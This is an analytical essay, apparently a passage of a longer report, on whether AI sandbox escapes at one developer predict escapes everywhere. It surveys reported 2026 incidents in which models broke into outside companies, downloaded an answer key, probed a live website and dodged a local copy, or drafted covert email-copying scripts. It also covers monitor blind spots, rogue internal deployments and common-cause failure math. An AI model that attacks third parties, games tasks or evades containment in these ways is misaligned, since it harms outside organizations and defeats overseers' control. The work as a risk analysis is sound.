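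The made-up figures from the earlier worked example show how much it matters to judge each stage separately. They start with a 10% chance that the system is strong. If the exit from OpenAI counts as an open door, which is the reading least favorable to the argument, and the Hugging Face break-in counts as a success against a sound safeguard, that chance rises to about 68%. The system would then have about a 63% chance of beating the next sound safeguard.

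Suppose the exposed credentials and thousands of cooperating copies would have let ordinary systems break into Hugging Face 30% of the time instead of 5%. The chance that the system is strong then rises only to about 26%, and its chance of beating the next sound safeguard rises to 27%, still twice the 13.5% from before the incident. Even on this fairly skeptical assumption, other organizations should be more worried than they were, but far from certain that they would be next.

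### A general warning or a badly built sandbox

OpenAI writes that the lessons of the incident "extend to the entire AI industry". It argues that organizations should now expect attackers that work together, never tire and find unknown flaws at machine speed. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot.

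Outside experts were less inclined to generalize. Casper and Saxe had criticized the sandbox before OpenAI published the details, and the details mostly support their criticism. OpenAI says that blocking direct internet access was not enough when agents could reach other services that were online. It has since removed the package store from this research environment, and it could presumably have done so before the test.

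OpenAI also has some incentive to favor the broader reading, because a problem that every company shares reflects less badly on the one where it happened first. However, OpenAI accepted that its security had failed and concluded that the incident was equally a failure of alignment. If that is right, a better sandbox would have contained the agents without changing what they were trying to do.

The experts' criticism explains the escape from OpenAI much better than the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's sandbox had nothing to do with how well Hugging Face had secured its own clusters, several of which the agents took over in half a day. But a complete cutoff from outside networks would probably have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, so the escape was probably avoidable even with agents this skilled.

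OpenAI could settle part of the dispute with two tests. In the first, it would run the same research model on the same tasks in a sandbox with no shared services. If the model still got out, the case for a general warning would be much stronger. In the second, a weaker model would try the original setup without access to the stronger model's discoveries. If it escaped too, the original sandbox would be mostly to blame.

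## Other escapes in 2026 and the lapses behind them

In most of the other escapes disclosed in 2026, the models did not have to break through anything to get online, because somebody had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. These cases fit the reply that an escape may show only one firm's lapse. But the same lapse affected four developers, because they had all hired the same testing company.

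### Anthropic's search of its records

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model broke into one of three real organizations.

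Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The security company Irregular built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

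The models needed no skill to get out, but they did need some to break into other organizations. Anthropic describes the techniques as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords, and says the models found no complex flaws. The research model's break-in also reflects a strong selection effect, because a model that can scan thousands of organizations will tend to end up at a badly defended one. One in 9,000 isn't a success rate, since scanning a target doesn't mean attacking it.

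In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. The first search had missed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases as serious.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept writing that everything they reached was simulated. It now thinks Mythos 5's reasoning was biased toward that conclusion. When researchers reran the model from points in the transcript and made it clearer that its surroundings were real, it usually attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

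### Three more developers

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that its models had done much the same thing. According to OpenAI (2026), a model broke into a real website, apparently through a basic security flaw. The website's address matched the name of a fictional target.

On August 5, Meta confirmed a case in which its model Muse Spark 1.1 hacked another company during testing. A Meta spokesperson told CNN that the cause was "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). A person familiar with the matter told Mann that the model had changed the other company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

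Google said nothing publicly until September, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. In The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google's Heather Adkins says the model found public information online and guessed login details for sites it had wrongly identified as part of the test. Gemini stopped in all three cases, according to Google, which saw no need to announce the break-ins because nobody had suffered damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports a second reason, that Google thought its safety checks had worked.

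Three stops are weak evidence, because a model that stopped only half the time would still stop three times in a row one time in eight. Anthropic's research model also stopped when it realized its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a human mistake in one evaluation. Its engineers had picked a company name they believed was fictional, and internet access was on when it should have been off. In a handful of runs, models from several developers attacked the website of a real company with that name. Irregular says the site lacked several common security practices, so most leading models could easily exploit it. It concludes that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model.

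Irregular also says that its staff typically run thousands of simulations within two or three days, and that the logs are full of hacking that the models are supposed to do. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Anthropic's earliest case dates from January and Google's from May, so the mistake probably went unnoticed for months.

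Parts of this account don't match what Irregular's customers have said. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, while Anthropic says its first three incidents happened in three different scenarios. Irregular also says it waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, but it published its account on August 14, five weeks before Google confirmed anything. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of wording that made several break-ins sound like one. When The Record asked whether other clients had the same problem, Irregular would not give details.

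### Cases elsewhere

Another case, which did not involve Irregular, concerned Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Next Web (2026) reports that Frontier Security, an American firm, was testing the model in a sandbox built on AISI's benchmark software. Instead of solving its task, Kimi K3 went online and downloaded the answer key, without breaking into anything.

It is less clear who was at fault. The Next Web says that a misconfiguration had left outgoing access open. StartupCafe's *Un model de inteligență artificială chinezesc a scăpat dintr-un mediu de testare* says that the sandbox blocked some kinds of traffic and the model used programming tools to get around this. If so, the barrier was incomplete rather than absent. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, describes a dispute over the model's guardrails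 and the sandbox's configuration. In The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, Frontier Security's founder blamed the model, saying it lacked guardrails. But Moonshot wasn't running the test, so the escape isn't evidence about Moonshot's own sandboxes.

In October, agents got past a barrier that researchers had put up to stop them. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs, which says it used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The agents had to get official answers to problems that don't exist in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, with repeated instructions never to give up. On October 20, about 40 of them began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' login details and private records. Epoch AI noticed and set up a channel for the agents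 to write to its staff. Within three hours, the agents had sent 487 messages and made more than 36,000 requests to a test address Epoch AI had prepared.

The researchers then moved the experiment to a local copy of the website. Some agents detected that it was a copy and got back to the real one. This took more skill than leaving an open sandbox, but a local copy is a weak barrier if the agents can still reach the internet. Epoch AI could not confirm which model was involved.

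In another case, in June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. Opening a file that a website has left unprotected takes much less skill than getting past a login, so this case supports premise 1 only if the agent had to get past some barrier. In September, Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that another OpenAI agent had taken over a forum.

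| System | Barrier | Defeated or missing | Whose lapse | What it reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model (Anthropic) | Isolation from the internet | Missing | Irregular's setup, which Anthropic had not checked | Three organizations' systems | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Early Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | The same | Missing | The same | Third parties' systems | Anthropic, in August |
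| OpenAI models | The same | Missing | Irregular's setup | A real website and its data | Irregular |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | The same | Missing | Irregular's setup | One company's systems | Irregular |
| Gemini (Google) | The same | Missing | Irregular's setup | Three companies' systems | Irregular |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Limits on outgoing connections | Missing or incomplete | Disputed | A public answer key | Frontier Security |
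| Gemini 4 Argon (Google), according to Trajectory Labs | Local copy of a website | Defeated by some agents | Trajectory Labs | Epoch AI's live website | Epoch AI |

In every row, the system reached external machines. Anthropic says none of the models in its first three incidents copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. No account of the other cases mentions a system that kept running beyond its operator's control.

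### Whether a lapse explains these cases

The lapse explains most of what happened, so what happened is only weak evidence of how capable the models are. An unintended internet connection is like the open door in the earlier worked example, where leaving through it raised the chance that a system was strong only from 10% to 10.5%. The break-ins raise that chance a little more, to about 12% if a strong system gets into a badly defended website 95% of the time and an ordinary one 80% of the time. The system's chance of beating the next sound safeguard is then about 15%, compared with 13.5% before anything happened. The Hugging Face break-in raised that chance to between 27% and 63%, depending on the assumptions.

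The 80% is a guess, but it should probably be high, because Irregular said that most leading models could easily exploit the site. Irregular has an interest in making the incident sound unremarkable, but Anthropic and OpenAI also say their models used basic methods.

The lapse explains much less about why the models were willing to attack outsiders, which matters for premise 4. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a model behaving aggressively in what it thinks is an exercise is doing what the exercise called for. Anthropic took the same view in July. But Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and went ahead, assuming that the company must be part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often in Anthropic's reruns, which added hints that nobody had authorized the attack.

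Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would attack a real target. But Mythos 5 had also stated that the real internet was simulated.

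Stronger isolation would have prevented the incidents, as Anthropic says. Anthropic also tested the filters for dangerous cyber activity that it uses on its released model Claude Fable 5, and found that they would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. It had switched such filters off for the evaluations in which the incidents occurred. However, a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning kept describing everything as simulated and the monitor treated that as true. Such a monitor could fail at any organization that used it on a model with the same habit.

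### One lapse or four

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all had the same open connection because one supplier, Irregular, made a mistake. The four cases are therefore closer to one piece of evidence that such gaps are common across the industry than to four. A developer that never used Irregular has little reason to think, from these cases alone, that its own sandboxes are open.

It has more reason to ask whether it checks its suppliers. Anthropic says that either company could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the runs as they happened or read the logs more thoroughly. OpenAI, Meta and Google also learned of the problem from Irregular, not from their own checks. Each of the four companies could have checked on its own, so their failure to do so is better evidence of a common weakness than the open connection is.

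Developers may find it hard to avoid sharing a tester. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, citing CNBC, puts Irregular's staff at about 35 and quotes an executive at another startup who says that few organizations can do this work at the highest level. Outside testing also provides an independent check that a company can't get by testing its own models.

### How many incidents there were

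There is no agreed way to count these cases. Irregular says that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue and are not materially separate. Counting by developer gives four, and counting the incidents each company describes gives nine: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI and Meta. Nine is not the number of victims, because models from several developers attacked the same website.

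Public databases add to the confusion by recording the same break-ins more than once. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, recorded Anthropic's three break-ins in July as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), again in August, together with OpenAI's and Meta's cases, as *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), and again in September as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Someone who counted entries would think the problem was getting worse. The AI Incident Database lists Meta's case separately from Anthropic's. Press reports can also add to the confusion. The Irish Times connects Irregular with the Hugging Face break-in, although OpenAI says the two were separate.

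Near misses are even harder to classify. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Because nothing got out, most counts of escapes would omit the incident.

The rate depends even more on the denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000. Four in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, which is lower only because Anthropic searched more records in which an incident was unlikely. The rate among runs that had an open connection would be the most useful, since it would show how often a model takes the opportunity, but Anthropic has not said how many such runs there were. If there were only a few thousand, the models were much more likely to attack outsiders when they could than "three in 141,006"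 suggests.

A low rate is also less reassuring for a company that runs many tests. If each run had an independent 1 in 47,000 chance of an incident, 100,000 runs would produce at least one about 88% of the time. Real runs are not independent, since four of Anthropic's six incidents involved the same scenario and the same victim. One badly designed exercise can cause several break-ins even if thousands of well-designed ones cause none.

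The disclosures also came in a different order from the break-ins. OpenAI disclosed first, in July, followed by Anthropic, Meta and Google, but at least some of the other break-ins came before the one at Hugging Face. The sequence of disclosures is therefore not evidence that the problem spread from one developer to the next. The other cases became public later because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search, and Irregular then told its other customers. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. The number of known cases thus depends heavily on who has looked, and developers that have reported nothing may not have searched.

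### Which "everywhere" these cases support

These cases support the claim that comparable systems will escape at several developers, but not for the reason the argument gives. Alder's Heron and Birch's Wren both got out because the two companies had sent them to the same tester, which had left its network open. Neither model needed an ability that works against every kind of safeguard. If the tester closes the connection, neither company's models will be able to escape that way.

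The evidence that an escaped system will break into other organizations is weaker. The models got into real companies, but mostly ones with poor defenses, and none of the accounts describes a break-in at another AI developer. Ordinary obstacles also slowed the models down. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, and it spent part of its run trying and failing to get money for one before it found another way to sign up. The registry's security systems later removed its package.

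In AISI's July tests, an escape by one developer's model did help another developer's model. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that a different lab's agent had left where anyone could find it. Both agents were working on the same challenge, so GPT-5.6 Sol had good reason to look for such things. A model doing unrelated work at another company would be less likely to find the token or have a use for it.

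## How much safeguards differ between organizations, and whether they fail together

Premise 3 is that other organizations' safeguards are not much stronger than the ones an AI system has just defeated. Even if that is true, the other safeguards may still hold. Five sandboxes could be equally strong but each have a different flaw, so an AI that had found one flaw would have to find another at the next organization. So it matters both how much the safeguards differ in strength and whether they tend to fail for the same reasons.

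### Security levels

Researchers often describe a developer's security on a five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, which the research organization RAND (2024) proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND defined each level by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop. It interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
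| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions in the world |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it, so the scale works much like the single number *S* in the threshold model. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification and warns that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organization from the others.

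In SL3, RAND grouped insiders with outside criminals because defending against them costs about the same. The necessary measures only partly overlap, though, so a company could be good at stopping one and bad at stopping the other. An AI agent with tools and access from its developer is roughly in the position of an insider, and SL2 does not cover insiders at all. Heron's exit from Alder would therefore test protection against insiders, and its break-in at Birch would test protection against outsiders.

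The scale also covers only the theft of weights, which no account of the 2026 escapes reports. A developer could guard its weights at SL4 and still send a model to a tester who had left an internet connection open. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND study, so even close knowledge of the scale did not prevent that mistake.

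Some protections for weights don't depend much on how clever the attacker is. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, according to RAND, which recommends at SL4 hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about five and a half years. A more skilled AI would need just as long unless it got around the hardware. An escape through a software flaw at one company is therefore weak evidence that weights could be copied out of another company that used such a limit.

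It is hard to tell from public information which security level each developer has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, said that labs' levels were not publicly stated anywhere. The top level was probably still mostly a goal in 2026, since *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May of that year, is only the first revision of a standard for it.

Organizations outside the AI industry may have much weaker security. When estimating how feasible each attack was, RAND assumed that an average tech company was at SL1, which it considers too weak to reliably stop any but the most trivial attackers. RAND also lists US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. So an AI as capable as the best human attackers might get into almost any organization, but breaching an SL1 company would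 not show that an AI is nearly that capable.

### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compares nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The area most relevant to escape is "existential safety", which includes whether a company has technical controls to detect and prevent misaligned behavior by the AI it uses internally, as well as the company's long-term strategy and safety research.

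| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

The overall grades differ a lot, which counts against premise 3. In existential safety, however, the best companies score only slightly higher than the worst, and all score near the bottom of the scale. Those grades support the view that no developer is ready to contain a very capable system.

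Neither column measures how hard it is to escape a sandbox. The Future of Life Institute says it could not assess what companies spend on protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it. It relied mainly on public documents and answers to its own survey, which four of the nine companies didn't return. It could not independently check the companies' claims. A company that does good work in private would get a low grade. The evidence also stops on June 3, 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and before any of the developers had disclosed the incidents at Irregular.

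The four highest-rated companies are the same four whose models broke into outside organizations through Irregular's open connection. This does not mean that good ratings go with bad containment. These companies build some of the most capable models and pay outsiders to test them. The Future of Life Institute reasonably counts outside testing in a company's favor, but in this case the models got online through the outside tester. A low-rated company that never hired a tester would have avoided this accident but might still have much weaker safeguards.

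The ratings also treat different kinds of companies alike. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit the way Mistral develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes open-weight models, as do the three Chinese companies in the index.

### Rogue deployments inside four developers

Outsiders rarely get to examine a developer's safeguards from the inside. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), however, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This would be an escape even if the agents never left the company's own machines.

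METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR's single conclusion for all four companies doesn't show that they were equally secure, though it may seem to support premise 3, because METR tried not to invite prominent comparisons between them. The companies could redact information that concerned them, and any participant, including one with worse safeguards, could have left partway through without METR saying so. METR also found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, which is a hint of real differences between them.

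The July incident at OpenAI roughly fits METR's conclusion, since the agents went undetected for more than a week but couldn't keep running once staff stopped the tests. On this evidence, agents may be able to escape easily at several developers, but each developer may also be able to stop them easily if somebody notices.

METR's assessment period ended on March 16, 2026, so the assessment provides little evidence about later models. METR expected that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

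### Open-weight models and the strongest organization

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's safeguards no longer contain the model. RAND similarly notes that securing particular copies of a published model against theft no longer has any value. Everyone who runs the model has to provide their own safeguards, and some will not. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the strongest closed ones.

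Even a published model might escape from some computers and never from others. Suppose Birch publishes Wren. A hobbyist might run it with full internet access, while a bank runs it on machines with no outside connection. Wren could escape from the hobbyist's computer on the first day and never escape from the bank's machines. Publication widens the range of safeguards to include none at all.

One secure organization would make the claim about escape *everywhere* false, so premise 3 must be true of even the best-defended one. This makes the claim quite hard to establish, because security seems to differ a lot between organizations and outsiders know little about security at the best-defended ones.

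An escaped AI could do serious harm without escaping everywhere. If it is looking for computing power, it needs only one badly defended place to run. Agents took over much of Hugging Face's infrastructure without defeating the safeguards of any AI developer except OpenAI. If every AI developer but one were secure, the claim that an AI would escape everywhere would be false, but the one failure could still be a catastrophe. People who rightly reject that claim because some company has excellent security may therefore still be wrong to feel safe.

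### Programs that different people wrote

Long before anyone had to contain an AI, software engineers asked whether separately built systems fail independently. One proposal for making critical software reliable was to have several teams each write their own version of a program, run all the versions at once and use the majority answer. This gives the expected protection only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

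John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test inputs. Each version was very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the inputs, at least two versions failed, roughly ten times as many inputs as independent failures would have produced.

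The programmers tended to go wrong in the same places, even though they had not copied one another, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. The same could easily happen with sandboxes. Every developer that wants its agents to write software has to let them fetch packages somehow, and engineers at different organizations may independently leave a gap there.

However, no input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail. The failures were far from independent but also very far from universal, so the experiment falls well short of showing that all safeguards will fail together. But its inputs were random, and an AI trying to escape would look for inputs that work. By searching for the hard parts of the problem, it would probably find shared failures much more often than a random test does.

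### The common-cause formula

Reliability engineers use a simple model to estimate how much shared causes matter. Each safeguard fails with probability *p*, and a share *b* of those failures comes from a cause that makes every safeguard fail at once. The shared cause then occurs with probability *bp*, and each safeguard also fails independently with probability (1 − *b*)*p*.

Two safeguards can fail together because the shared cause strikes, or because each of them fails separately. The chance of both failing is about *bp* + (1 − *b*)²*p*². Dividing by *p* gives the chance that a second safeguard fails when one already has:

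P(second fails, given one failure) ≈ *b* + (1 − *b*)²*p*

The formula is an approximation for rare failures, because it ignores the small chance that a safeguard fails for both kinds of reason at once. With five organizations, the chance that all four others fail is, by similar reasoning, about *b* + (1 − *b*)⁵*p*⁴. The table uses made-up numbers, with *p* at 10%.

| Share of failures with a common cause (*b*) | Chance that a given second organization fails | Chance that all four others fail |
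|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 14% | 5% |
| 20% | 26% | 20% |
| 50% | 53% | 50% |

A small proportion of failures with a shared cause hardly changes the middle column but greatly changes the last one. If failures are independent, the chance that all four other organizations fail is 1 in 10,000. If just one failure in 20 has a common cause, the chance is 1 in 20. Almost all of the risk of failure everywhere then comes from the shared cause, so strengthening each organization's safeguards without addressing that cause does little to reduce the risk.

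By the same arithmetic, one organization that does things differently greatly reduces the chance that all of them fail together. Suppose four organizations share the cause, with *b* at 20%, and the fifth does not but fails just as often, 10% of the time. After a failure at one of the four, the chance that all the others fail drops from about 20% to about 2%, because the fifth organization's failures are unrelated to those of the other four.

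### Software monoculture

Daniel Geer and six other security specialists, including Bruce Schneier, applied this reasoning to the whole computer market in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). Most computers ran Microsoft's operating system, so an attack that worked on one would work on most of the others. Geer and his colleagues called this a monoculture, after a field planted with a single crop, and wanted governments and companies to use a wider mix of software. A trade association whose members included competitors of Microsoft published the report, so the publisher had an interest in the conclusion.

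Diversity in safeguards has a drawback, because widely used products are often popular for good reason. RAND advises organizations that invest little in security to use existing products, since home-made ones are more likely to add new weaknesses than to fix old ones. Following this advice makes each organization safer, but it also gives more of them the same weaknesses.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that five developers can each build their own sandbox or buy the same standard one. Each home-made sandbox fails 20% of the time, independently of the others. The standard one fails 5% of the time, but half of its failures have a common cause.

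| | Five home-made sandboxes | Five copies of the standard one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 67% | 14% |
| All five fail | 0.03% | 2.5% |

The standard sandbox makes an escape somewhere much less likely than home-made sandboxes do, but it makes an escape everywhere much more likely. It is clearly better if a single escape could be disastrous. If society could withstand escapes at four developers as long as a fifth stayed in control, home-made sandboxes have an advantage. A shared product also lets its supplier fix a flaw once for everybody, a benefit the table leaves out.

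Organizations already share some suppliers. Irregular supplied tests to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. OpenAI's agents got online through a package store that ran on another company's software, so that company's other customers presumably had the same previously unknown flaws. The flaws endangered only those customers that also chose to let untrusted agents reach their own package stores.

### Alignment techniques that fail together

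Developers may also share the training methods meant to stop a system from trying to escape. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make such a technique fail. One of the techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. Another uses feedback from an AI instead, and a third, weak-to-strong generalization, uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

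These three techniques share five of the seven weaknesses. All of them could fail if a model learned to deceive early in its training, if AI capability grew too far or too suddenly, or if judging a piece of work were about as hard as doing it. They could also fail if training on a narrow bad habit made a model misbehave much more broadly, or if a model drew dangerous lessons from its alignment training. Dung and Mai say the weaknesses overlap because all three techniques fit into the same standard way of building a model. The techniques are also cheap to apply, which gives every developer a reason to choose them.

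Other techniques fail under different conditions. Representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, has only two of the seven weaknesses. "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act, clearly has only one, its high cost. A developer that used it would be like the fifth organization in the earlier example, but competition makes developers unlikely to use it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could more easily pay for it.

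They stress that their analysis is exploratory. It rests on theoretical arguments about each technique, not measured failure rates, so it can't be used to estimate *b*. It does show what to look for, and its arithmetic is more worrying when combined with the common-cause formula. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If a fifth of the failures have a common cause, all ten fail together about 2% of the time, so a single technique that failed only 1% of the time would be safer than all ten combined.

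Shared alignment failures support premise 4 of the escape argument more than premise 3, because they affect whether systems at different developers try to escape, not how strong the sandboxes are. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes cheated on cybersecurity tasks, which is consistent with a common cause in training. But in AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so models trained with similar methods can evidently still behave very differently.

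### Other shared causes

Monitoring could also have a common cause of failure. METR found that the most advanced models at the four developers relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring this reasoning is likely to work. If one developer adopted a new way of building models that let them do hard tasks without readable reasoning, and the others copied it, this monitoring would weaken at all of them at around the same time, without any AI having to break it.

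Competition could also make safeguards fail together. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approach certain danger limits, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If each company waits for the others to pause, one company's decision to carry on despite a warning makes the rest more likely to carry on too.

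The AI's ability also acts as a common cause, because a strong system threatens every safeguard it faces. In the earlier worked example, one escape from a sound safeguard raised the chance of beating the next from 13.5% to about 62%. The common-cause formula gives the same result if *b* is about 60%. But the formula then gives about a 60% chance that the system beats all of the next four safeguards, compared with 44% in the example. The formula's figure is higher because in it a shared cause always defeats every organization, while in the example even a strong system fails 10% of the time at each safeguard.

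The formula also leaves out the selection effect, because it gives every organization the same chance of failure. Both problems make it overstate the chance of an escape everywhere, perhaps by a lot. It is still useful as a warning against the opposite mistake of multiplying five small probabilities together as if the organizations had nothing in common.

After an escape, investigators can often use its cause to make a better estimate than an average value of *b*. If the cause was a flaw in a commercial product, organizations that use the product in the same way should assume they have the flaw too, and those that have never used it can mostly ignore that finding. If the system found a new flaw in software that only the first organization runs, the others can't protect themselves by checking for that flaw, but they are trying to contain the same kind of system.

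## Measured rates of AI progress and of security repair

Some organizations may be able to contain today's AI systems. According to premise 5, they won't be able to for long, because AI ability grows faster than organizations can strengthen their defenses. How soon an AI could escape everywhere also depends on these two rates.

Suppose that escaping from the best-defended organization takes 16 times as much skilled attack work as escaping from the worst-defended one. The factor of 16 is made up, since nobody has measured it. A system that has just become able to escape from the worst-defended organization must then double its ability four times to escape from the best-defended one. That takes 16 months if its ability doubles every four months, about 12 months if it doubles every 89 days, and about 26 months if it doubles every 196 days. METR measured the 89-day and 196-day doubling times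 for a different quantity, the length of task that AI systems can complete.

If the best-defended organization also doubles the strength of its safeguards every eight months, ability gains on it only half as fast, and the 16 months become 32. If it doubles them every four months, ability never catches up. In general,

months until escape = log₂(*R*) / (1/*d* − 1/*s*)

where *R* is how many times more work the best safeguard demands, *d* is the doubling time of ability in months, and *s* is the doubling time of the safeguard's strength. If *s* is no longer than *d*, the escape never comes.

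| Ability doubles every | Safeguard stays the same | Safeguard doubles every 8 months | Safeguard doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 12 months | 18 months | 43 months |
| 4 months | 16 months | 32 months | Never |
| 196 days | 26 months | 132 months | Never |

When the two rates are close, a modest error in either can change the estimate from three years to eleven. The other organizations have less time than the best-defended one. If five organizations are spread evenly across the range, each twice as hard to escape as the one before, then at one doubling every four months the second has only four months after the first escape.

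Real safeguards tend to improve in jumps. A rebuilt sandbox that takes four times as much work to escape would give its owner eight more months at that rate, but no further time until the next improvement.

### How fast ability is growing

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 196 days since 2019. In May, AISI estimated that METR's stricter 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, and models were already exceeding earlier projections on AISI's own cybersecurity tasks.

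The long horizons are the least certain, partly because a model that passes nearly every task in a test could be slightly or far better than the test requires. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those would take a person. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon came out at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned on its online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

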